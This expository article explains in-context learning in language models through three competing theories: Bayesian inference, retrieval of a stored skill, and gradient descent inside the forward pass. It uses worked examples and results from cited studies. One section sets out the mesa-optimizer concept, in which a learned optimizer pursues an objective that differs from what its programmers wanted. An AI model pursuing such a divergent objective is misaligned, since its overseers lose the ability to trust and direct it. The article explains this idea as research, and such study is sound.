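# In-Context Learning as Bayesian Inference, Task Retrieval or Optimization

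## What in-context learning is and why its nature is disputed

In-context learning occurs when examples of a task in a language model's prompt improve its performance at that task without changing its weights. It became widely known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in 2020. At the time, engineers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put examples into the prompt and let GPT-3 continue the text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly without examples, 68.0 percent with one example in the prompt, and 71.2 percent with as many as would fit (typically 10 to 100).

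A short prompt of this kind might read:

```
Orders from abroad doubled. → positive
The company closed two of its plants. → negative
Sales fell for the third year running. → negative
Profits beat the forecast. →
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, an input paired with its output. The last line is the query, the input whose output the model must supply. No line states the task, but according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, such examples still convey the kind of input to expect (here, business news), the possible outputs, the format, and the rule that maps inputs to outputs.

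Before the model runs, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, which in GPT-3 is a list of 12,288 numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads. A head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions and copies information from those that match best, so a label three lines up can affect the prediction after the last arrow. A feedforward network in the same layer then processes each position separately. The heads and the network both add their results to the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the example, "positive" should get most of the probability.

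A forward pass is one run through the model's layers. The weights are the numbers that determine what each head compares and what each feedforward network computes. Training sets them, and they don't change while the model reads a prompt. The activations are the vectors the model computes from the prompt, so they differ between prompts. Whatever GPT-3 gains from the three demonstrations must therefore be in its activations, and researchers disagree about what it finds or builds there.

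### The question that the GPT-3 paper left open

Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation of their work that it was unclear whether GPT-3 learns new tasks "from scratch" when it reads the prompt or recognizes tasks that it learned in training. They described a spectrum between the two. At one end, the training text contained demonstrations like those in the prompt. Further along, the model has seen the same task in a different format, or has to adapt to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the other end, it learns an entirely new skill. They thought GPT-3's place on the spectrum might vary with the task. Unscrambling words and using made-up words seemed to be candidates for learning from scratch, whereas the ability to translate must have come from pretraining.

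Accuracy figures such as those for TriviaQA cannot show whether the model is learning the task from the demonstrations or using them to identify a task it already knew. Accuracy rises with the number of demonstrations in either case.

Researchers have explained in-context learning in three ways. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) hold in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers a latent task, the unobserved rule or topic that the demonstrations share. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) suggest in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that demonstrations often serve to locate "an already learned task". Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that the forward pass fits a small internal model to the demonstrations by reducing its error on them.

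Inference and retrieval are closely related, and the Stanford post explains Xie and colleagues' theory as a way of "locating" concepts that the model already has. Optimization seems more distinct. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly describes two competing theories, one based on task inference and stored patterns and the other on learned optimization. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists Bayesian inference and the emulation of gradient descent as separate perspectives.

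### Bayes' rule with two tasks

The inference view is based on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose a model has learned two tasks for labeling business news. Task A labels good news "positive" and bad news "negative", while task B swaps the labels. Each task gives its preferred label with probability 0.8 and the other label with probability 0.2. Task A was far more common in the training text, so before any demonstration the model assigns prior probabilities of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B.

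Now a demonstration arrives with a swapped label, "Orders from abroad doubled. → negative". The likelihood of the demonstration under a task is the probability that the task would have produced it, which is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, giving 0.18 for A and 0.08 for B, and then rescales the two so that they sum to one. This gives B a revised probability of 0.31, called the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next demonstration.

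The model still has to answer the query. It could bet everything on the likelier task, but the Bayesian answer is to take the prediction of each task and average them, weighting each by its posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(output | query, demonstrations) = Σ p(output | query, task) × p(task | demonstrations)

with the sum running over all the tasks. (*The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) has the same formula for in-context learning with an integral in place of the sum, for the case where tasks vary continuously.) With three swapped demonstrations in a row the numbers develop as follows.

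| Demonstrations | Probability of task A | Probability of task B | Predicted probability of a swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The two examples change only the weights on two rules the model already had before the prompt, although its shift from ordinary labels to the new rule looks like learning from the outside. A task with a prior of exactly zero keeps a posterior of zero however many demonstrations support it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The tasks a real model can do in context therefore depend heavily on how wide a range of tasks it retains from pretraining and whether it can combine parts of old tasks into new ones.

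### Loss functions and gradient steps

The optimization view uses the idea of a loss function, a formula that turns a model's errors into a single number. The aim of training is to make that number small.

The smallest possible model has one adjustable weight, w, and predicts an output by multiplying the input by w. One demonstration pairs the input 1 with the output 2, and another pairs 2 with 4. The right value of w is 2, but if w starts at 0, both predictions are 0 and the errors are 2 and 4. A common choice of loss is half the mean of the squared errors, which is 5 here.

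The gradient of the loss measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as w changes. A gradient step moves w in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step takes w from 0 to 1 and the loss from 5 to 1.25. The second takes w to 1.5 and the loss to about 0.31. For a query of 3, the prediction goes from 0 to 3 to 4.5, approaching 6.

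Pretraining essentially applies this procedure to every weight of a large network, with a loss that measures how badly the network predicts the next token. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that a second, much smaller process of the same kind runs inside the forward pass. In GPT-3, w would then be a pattern in the activations. Errors on the demonstrations would make up the in-context loss, and the 175 billion trained weights would stay fixed.

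### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

A model that works in this way would be running an optimization process of its own, a possibility AI safety researchers had described before GPT-3 existed. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights and scores them by the loss. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it. Hubinger and colleagues say that ordinary image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, although training has shaped them to make few errors.

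The training procedure that sets a model's weights is the base optimizer. If the resulting model is itself an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). Its objective, the mesa-objective, is not written by programmers but is whatever happened to give good results in training, and it may differ from what the programmers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching the door of a maze, where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors, the agent may still navigate well but head for some other red object.

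In-context learning is an obvious place to look for this. Hubinger and colleagues judged that research on meta-learning, the training of models that can themselves learn, came closest to producing mesa-optimizers, and Brown and colleagues describe in-context learning as the inner loop of just such a process. If the optimization view is right about language models, they run a mesa-optimizer whenever a few-shot prompt comes in: the candidates are settings of the small internal model, and the objective is the error on the demonstrations. If the model only looks up a skill that it has stored, it is hard to say what it is searching through or scoring, and in-context learning seems to belong with the bottle cap. (Bayesian inference is harder to place, because it too weighs candidates against data.)

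The 2019 definition makes the question difficult to settle for two reasons. First, it concerns internal structure, so good behavior on few-shot prompts cannot show that a model meets it, and researchers have to find out which algorithm the network runs. Second, the definition is imprecise about borderline cases. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, and Evan Hubinger said again in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that optimization is notoriously hard to define. Two people could agree on every detail of a circuit that takes one gradient step and still disagree about whether one step counts as a search.

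According to *Foundational Challenges*, as long as nobody understands how in-context learning works, it is difficult to predict how a prompt will change a model's behavior in deployment, including whether it might bring out dangerous capabilities or get around safeguards. But that concern should not rest entirely on the label "mesa-optimizer". A process that fits a line to ten data points might meet the definition, yet it would be far from what most worried Hubinger and colleagues, which was optimizers whose objectives and procedures extend to the real world.

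### Two kinds of model

Much of the evidence comes from synthetic-task transformers, which are small networks that researchers train from scratch on tasks they generate themselves rather than on ordinary text. In the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, each training example was a new regression problem. The researchers drew a random linear rule, produced ten demonstrations of it, and trained the network to predict the output for one more input. Some of these networks had a single layer, with a simplified form of attention. The advantage of such experiments is that researchers know exactly which tasks the network was trained on and can compare its weights with weights derived on paper. GPT-3, by contrast, learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and nobody knows in detail which tasks that text contained.

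Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers have conflated in-context learning in networks trained only on regression problems with in-context learning in language models. A regression-trained network is tested on the same family of tasks it was trained on, and it learns to expect a fixed sequence of input-output pairs followed by a query. Language models have neither advantage. Shen and colleagues also separate two claims. The weaker is that, for a given task, there exist weights with which a transformer carries out gradient descent. The much stronger claim is that the weights that emerge from pretraining on natural data do so for any well-defined task. Constructions and regression experiments support the weaker claim, and Shen and colleagues regard the stronger one as an open hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues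 expected their own findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, concede that the earlier regression set-up "forced" in-context learning on the network. They therefore trained transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do, and report that a gradient-based learning process still emerged. This removes one of the two differences from language models, but the sequences still came from artificial dynamical systems, so the result may not hold for text.

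The inference view also still has to be shown to apply to existing language models. Xie and colleagues tested their theory on transformers that they had trained on a small artificial dataset, built so that each document had a latent task behind it. A table in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), lists the models used in each study. Four of the five studies it files under regression used specially designed models, while most of those that changed the labels in the prompt used existing language models. So the disagreement between the views is partly between researchers who studied different kinds of models.

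How a transformer learns in context can depend on its training data, even among transformers trained on synthetic tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the current state sets the odds for the next. When the set was small, the network learned to identify which chain had produced the sequence and apply the odds it had stored for that chain, and it failed on chains outside the set. When the set was large, the network instead counted what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also works for new chains. For sets of intermediate size, it first used counting, then gradually shifted to identifying the chain as training continued. Gibson and colleagues traced the two behaviors to separate circuits.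 Their result makes it unlikely that transformers in general learn in context by a single mechanism, but it does not show which behavior to expect from GPT-3, because there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a corpus of web text.

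## The view that the model infers a latent task

The sentences of a document are usually related. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognizes the opening words as a biography can predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues argue that models learn to infer the kind of document during pretraining, and that few-shot prompts work because models use the same ability to infer what the demonstrations share. In their example, the first line of the prompt gives Einstein's nationality, the second gives Gandhi's, and the last ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

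### Documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models

To turn this idea into a theorem, Xie and colleagues needed an exact description of how documents are generated, so they used hidden Markov models. In these models, each state of a Markov chain produces one token, and the reader sees only the tokens. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". A table of transition probabilities gives how likely a nationality is to follow a name, and the state "nationality" produces words such as "German" or "Indian".

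Xie and colleagues model each document as starting with a random draw of a latent task, which they call a concept and write as θ. The concept sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generates the whole document. A biography and a recipe, for example, would come from models with different transition probabilities, and the pretraining corpus is drawn from a mixture of many such models.

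A few-shot prompt does not come from this mixture. Within a demonstration, the tokens follow the concept's transition probabilities, but a separator such as a line break then ends the demonstration and the next one starts afresh. The step from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" hardly ever occurs in a real biography, so the prompt is very improbable under every concept, including the right one. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a standard result on how a posterior settles on one answer as data accumulate, typically assumes independent observations from the same distribution as the model. Xie and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that inference can succeed despite the mismatch.

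### How the wrong concepts drop out

Let D stand for the n demonstrations, x for the query, y for a possible output and θ₀ for the concept behind the prompt. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model reproduces the pretraining distribution p exactly. Its prediction is then the posterior predictive, with an integral over concepts in place of a sum over tasks. The weight of each concept is its likelihood p(D, x | θ) times its prior p(θ). Dividing every likelihood by the same number, p(D, x | θ₀), does not change which output comes out on top. It gives

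p(y | D, x) ∝ ∫ p(y | D, x, θ) exp(n rₙ(θ)) p(θ) dθ

with rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(D, x | θ) / p(D, x | θ₀)].

The quantity rₙ(θ) measures, per demonstration, how well θ accounts for the prompt compared with the right concept, θ₀. For θ₀, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the factor exp(n rₙ) stays at 1 at any prompt length. For any other concept, if rₙ converges to a negative value, the factor shrinks exponentially with n.

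Suppose there are three concepts, and the right one has a prior of only 0.1. A similar concept has a prior of 0.6 and an rₙ of −0.2, and a very different one has a prior of 0.3 and an rₙ of −1. (In a real prompt rₙ would fluctuate, but here it stays constant.)

| Demonstrations | Factor for the similar concept | Factor for the different concept | Posterior of the right concept | Posterior of the similar concept |
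|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.018 | below 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.0003 | below 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

After five demonstrations, the very different concept has almost no probability left. The similar concept becomes more probable at first, because it gains some of the probability that the very different one loses, and it takes about forty demonstrations to rule out. By then, averaging over the concepts gives almost the same prediction as using the right concept alone.

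### The distinguishability condition

Everything depends on whether rₙ really becomes negative. The tokens inside a demonstration favor the right concept on average, but the unnatural junctions between demonstrations could happen to favor a wrong one. Xie and colleagues measure the evidence inside a demonstration with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-probability lost by predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. Let KLⱼ(θ) be the loss from using θ to predict the j-th token of a demonstration, and let each demonstration have k tokens. They call the prompt's concept distinguishable if, for every other concept θ,

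KL₁(θ) + KL₂(θ) + … + KLₖ(θ) > s + d

Here s and d are upper bounds on the error the junctions can introduce. The start error s is log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability of any hidden state at the start of a document under θ₀. The delimiter error d increases with how much the concepts can differ in their probability of producing a separator. The Stanford AI Lab post calls the two sides of the inequality signal and noise.

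If the tokens of a demonstration lower rₙ by 0.5 and the junctions can raise it by at most 0.3, rₙ ends up below −0.2, close to the similar concept's value in the table. If the junctions could raise it by 0.6, the proof would no longer guarantee that rₙ is negative, although it might be.

Theorem 1 states that under this condition, and some regularity assumptions, as n goes to infinity,

arg max p(y | D, x) → arg max q(y | x)

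where q is the distribution that generated the prompt and "arg max" means the y with the highest probability. In words, the model's top answer becomes the best available answer, and its error rate falls to the lowest that any predictor could reach. The theorem does not cover the exact probabilities that the model gives to the outputs. It is also a statement about infinitely many demonstrations, and it doesn't give the number a real prompt would need.

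When the condition fails, the proof cannot rule out some rival concept that is very close to the right one. Such a rival also makes similar predictions, so confusing the two does limited harm. Xie and colleagues prove two versions of this result, one assuming that predictions vary smoothly with the concept and the other allowing the query length to vary. In both, the error above the unavoidable minimum falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each demonstration.

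Longer demonstrations should therefore help even when the extra text is unrelated to the mapping from input to output. Xie and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. Five demonstrations of 200 to 300 characters gave 69.8 percent accuracy, and five of 500 to 600 characters gave 70.7. Repeating the five short ones to match the longer length gave 69.6, while ten different short ones gave 71.4. The differences are in the predicted direction but small, and Xie and colleagues report no error margins. Later experiments with random labels examined another implication of the theory, that a model may be able to identify the task from a prompt with wrong labels because the inputs and format are evidence too.

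### The GINC experiments

Real networks only approximate their training distribution, so Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning) to test whether such networks still behave as the theory predicts. It has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities (analogous to people such as Einstein or Gandhi) with one of ten properties (analogous to attributes such as nationality), and a fixed table assigns a token to each combination. The concepts differ only in how likely each property is to follow another.

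The prompts contained between 0 and 64 demonstrations, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most probable token, so a perfect predictor would have scored 100 percent. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations of length 10, the average accuracies over five training runs were as follows:

| Model | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
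|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older architecture that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. It beat the transformers at every vocabulary size with fewer parameters, so in-context learning of this kind does not require attention. Xie and colleagues also found that the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same validation loss on the smallest vocabulary, 1.33, but the 16-layer model was more accurate in context. They suggest that size may help in-context learning beyond improving the fit to the training data. The evidence from this comparison is weak, though, because the 95 percent intervals (plus or minus 7.1 and 3.4 points) overlap.

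Three variations on the four-layer experiment test the theory more directly. When the training documents contained only one concept, additional demonstrations did not help. In-context learning also failed when the training data were random and contained every possible transition between tokens, so variety alone was not enough. It failed again when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from the training documents. This fits the theory, because a Bayesian predictor with a prior over five concepts should fail on a sixth. However, the theory then needs an addition to explain cases where a language model does learn a new task.

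GINC also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. In a version with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none, although accuracy could recover as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure is distracting at first, which matches the role of junction noise in the theory. The effect of order is harder to explain with the theory, because order would not matter if demonstrations counted as independent pieces of evidence. The junctions allow for some effect, but the theorems do not predict one this large.

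### Why next-token training should lead to inference

Xie and colleagues assume that training produces the right predictor. The reason to expect this is that next-token training minimizes the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on a case simple enough to work out by hand. Each training sequence comes from one of two equally common coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing marks which coin is in use. Half of all sequences open with heads and 34 percent open with two heads, so a first head is followed by another in 68 percent of cases. After one head, a network that predicts another with probability 0.68 has an average loss of 0.904 bits, compared with 0.962 bits if it predicts 0.8, the likelier coin's probability of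 heads.

Bayes' rule also gives 0.68. After one head, the posterior is 0.8 for the coin that favors heads and 0.2 for the other, so the weighted average of their predictions is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Neither coin has this bias, but the network learns to predict the average because that minimizes the loss when the source of the data is uncertain.

The general statement is that for any predictor Q,

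expected loss of Q = expected loss of the posterior predictive + average KL divergence of Q from the posterior predictive

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if Q makes the same predictions as the posterior predictive. Training that lowers the loss therefore pushes a network toward Bayesian prediction, even if no part of the network resembles Bayes' rule.

The argument is older than GPT-3. Ortega, Wang and colleagues showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) that networks with memory, trained across many tasks, come close to the optimal strategy because training turns a hard problem of sequential inference into an ordinary regression problem. The part of Bayesian inference that takes the most computation happens during training, and afterwards one pass through the network gives the answer.

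*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a practical tool, the prior-data fitted network. The user chooses a prior, such as a distribution over functions, and trains a transformer on datasets generated from it. Given a new dataset as input, the network then approximates the posterior predictive. It did so orders of magnitude faster than standard methods, which sample from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it for each new dataset. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from predictions to the posterior itself and drew samples similar in quality to those of the standard methods, but this required a special training set-up. Next-token training rewards only good predictions, so it gives no reason to expect that a language model's posterior over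 tasks can be extracted from the model.

The log-loss argument identifies the best possible predictor, but it applies equally to every architecture, so it doesn't show whether a given network can represent or learn that predictor. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out this gap in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. Xie and colleagues avoid it by assuming a perfect fit. They also assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the pretraining family. If it doesn't, optimal prediction in training implies little about prediction on the prompt. Neither assumption is easy to check for web text, where nobody can compute the exact posterior.

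### Small transformers against exact posteriors

Researchers have therefore turned to synthetic tasks for which they can compute the posterior exactly. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a ten-layer transformer approximated the Bayesian predictor on regression problems, though the approximation worsened as the number of dimensions and the number of components in the prior increased. In *Universal priors* (2026), a pretrained transformer stayed close to the exact Bayesian estimator for mixtures of 2, 5 and 10 randomly generated priors.

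Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks with so many possible answers that a network could not memorize them. In one task, each sequence reveals a new one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings. After ten pairs, ten outputs remain, and the exact posterior predictive assigns them equal probability. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states. At every position, the researchers compared the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of the network's prediction with that of the exact posterior predictive.

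On the mappings, the entropy of the predictions from a transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits. On the hidden Markov models, a transformer of similar size was off by 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, the length used in training, and by 0.029 bits at 50 steps. Two predictions can have equal entropy and still differ, so Agarwal and colleagues also computed the KL divergence, which was below 0.001 nats on both tasks (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

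These errors are very small, but the tasks are easier than they may sound. On the mappings, a network matches the Bayesian answer if it excludes the outputs already used and treats the rest as equally likely. On the hidden Markov models, each sequence has a header that gives the transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to track the current state but doesn't have to infer which model produced the sequence. In GINC, by contrast, the main thing to infer is the unknown concept.

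Agarwal and colleagues trained four kinds of network to compare architectures, including Mamba and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). They also added a task in which the network must recall an item's partner from a list of pairs. Mamba is a newer architecture that updates a running state, with the input controlling each update. The MLP receives the whole context at once and has no attention or recurrence.

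| Architecture | Error on mappings (bits) | Error on hidden Markov models (bits) | Accuracy on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

All four had the same optimum. The LSTM reached it only where it could summarize the evidence in a fixed form, the set of outputs already used. It failed on hidden Markov models here, despite succeeding on GINC. In GINC the same five models recur throughout training, so an LSTM can presumably store their transition tables in its weights, whereas here the table changes with every sequence. The transformer's results also vary widely. Its error of 0.049 bits in this comparison is about 650 times that of the transformer the researchers had tuned for the task, although both have about 2.7 million parameters.

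### Inferring which kind of rule applies

Each of those tasks draws its rules from a single class, but a few-shot prompt doesn't specify the class. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether transformers infer the class as well as the rule. In their first experiment, half of the sequences follow an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15, and half follow a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15.

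Suppose the first pair is 3 → 8. Both classes give it a probability of 1/16, so the odds remain even. If the second pair is 10 → 15, it fits the same shift of 5. The rotation class is narrower and allows only this output after the first pair, while an arbitrary mapping would produce it with probability 1/15. The posterior for a rotation therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.938, and a third consistent pair raises it to 0.995.

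A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the exact entropy, and one with 152 million parameters came within 0.005. But when the researchers replaced the numbers with symbols whose order changed in every sequence, and stated the new order in a header, the error was 1.28 bits, and it was still 1.17 bits with 316 million parameters. When the scrambled symbols kept the same meaning throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits. The small network could read the header, since it translated symbols into numbers with 100 percent accuracy when trained only to do that. When it had to translate and then add, its accuracy was 18.6 percent.

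The transformers did much better with rules that need no arithmetic. One class of mappings arranged the symbols in pairs, so that 3 → 8 implies 8 → 3. The small transformer was off by 0.011 bits when distinguishing these from arbitrary mappings with numbers, and by 0.009 bits with symbols that changed meaning in every sequence. It could also distinguish pairs from cycles of three, where neither class contains the other. Its entropy error on that task was about 0.077 bits, and its average error in the probability of each class was 0.001.

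The network failed on slightly harder arithmetic even with ordinary numbers. For rules of the form y = ax + b (modulo 17), the error was 1.11 bits, and a network with 25 million parameters did no better. In the rotation experiments, Dalal and colleagues had used longer training and a curriculum that began with mostly rotations to help the network learn. They tried neither here, so they leave open whether such rules are unlearnable or just hard to learn. Either way, a perfect fit cannot be taken for granted, because the Bayesian predictor was the optimum in all of these experiments and training missed it by more than a bit in some. On the rotations with changing symbols, the network still learned to exclude outputs already used, so it behaved roughly like a Bayesian predictor without rotations among its hypotheses.

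### Predicting a network's mistakes

If a network imitates a Bayesian predictor, it should make the same errors when the data break the assumptions it was trained on. Feder and Urbanke tested this with sequences drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. After training, they shuffled the labels so that the values no longer appeared independent. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence can never fit such a sequence, and they calculated that it would keep losing 2.237 bits per token compared with a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits per token and the transformer 2.309.

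In another test, they replaced the transition table for one or both values mid-sequence. The extra loss should be 0.173 bits for replacing one table and twice that, 0.345 bits, for replacing both. When both were replaced, the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. They acknowledge that any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The shuffled labels are better evidence because there the size of the error also matched.

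How much a network inferred also depended on its size and training. In a version with 16 symbols, the assignment of symbols to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. Two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that does not model the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the Bayesian predictor that models the pairs. For data of this kind, a weaker network can look like a Bayesian predictor for a simpler family of tasks than the one it was trained on.

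Feder and Urbanke state that a network whose loss matches the Bayesian predictor's does not necessarily compute a posterior. With the coins, the Bayesian prediction depends only on how many heads and tails have come up. A transformer could count them with its attention heads and use its feedforward networks to turn the counts into a probability. Its predictions would be exactly Bayesian even though no activation represented the probability of either coin.

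## The view that demonstrations retrieve a stored skill

GPT-3 was pretrained on a great deal of French and English text, and a few translated sentences in a prompt could hardly teach it either language. According to the retrieval view, the model uses such demonstrations to identify which of its skills to apply, and the skill itself is already stored in its weights.

### Locating a task

In *GPT-3*, a critical post about the paper in which Brown and colleagues introduced the model, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) separated "knowing how to do it" from "knowing we are doing it right now". Pretraining would teach GPT-3 arithmetic, and the demonstrations would only indicate that arithmetic was wanted. This was his best guess at what Brown and colleagues had in mind, but he didn't think their experiments tested it well. They put fifty solved problems in each arithmetic prompt, and a model that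 knows addition shouldn't need that many to recognize it. The fiftieth example could only rule out bizarre alternatives, such as a version of addition in which 52 means 37.

He also considered that GPT-3 might be able to learn any formal system from examples, including made-up arithmetics where the plus sign means something other than addition. The demonstrations would then matter a great deal, but he thought such an ability would be remarkable in a language model.

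Reynolds and McDonell called the retrieval of a known skill "task location" and looked for prompts that would locate a task without any demonstrations. They tested French-to-English translation on two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and the larger Curie. Their simplest prompt gave the French sentence after the label "French:" and ended with "English:" for the model to complete. Another described a masterful translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase". They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

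| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt without demonstrations scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten, and adding ten demonstrations to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points. A single demonstration lowered the colon prompt's score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that GPT-3 had treated the demonstration as part of a continuing story.

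The results on Babbage are less clear, because the colon prompt scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten demonstrations. OpenAI had also reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 demonstrations, higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of limits on OpenAI's service. Their scores for OpenAI's one-demonstration prompt were also well below the published ones.

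For translation on Curie, the demonstrations seem to have done little more than identify the task. But translation is a favorable case for the retrieval view, because Brown and colleagues had already said that the ability to translate must come from pretraining. Reynolds and McDonell claimed only that GPT-3 is "often" not learning from demonstrations, and recommended demonstrations for tasks that need an unusual format or are hard to describe.

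### Compressing the demonstrations into a task vector

If demonstrations select a skill, the model's activations must represent which skill was selected. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the early layers compress the demonstrations into a single vector at the prompt's final arrow token, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query. These two steps are hard to separate in an ordinary forward pass because the early layers also have access to the query and the later layers to the demonstrations.

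Hendel and colleagues therefore ran the model twice. Suppose the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the right answer is "Yellow". In the first run, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and recorded the activation vector at the last arrow after a chosen layer. In the second run, the prompt contained only "Corn" and an arrow. At the chosen layer, they replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded vector, then let the remaining layers run. The vector came from a run without the real query, and the second run had no demonstrations, so any information about the task had to pass through the vector.

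They tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, choosing the layer for each model on separate examples. The best choice was always an intermediate layer. On average, the vector preserved about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that each model reached with an ordinary few-shot prompt, while the query alone gave accuracies of only 10 to 20 percent. The results for LLaMA 13B, a model from Meta, show how much the tasks differed:

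| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Ordinary few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Letter to next letter | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Letter to previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

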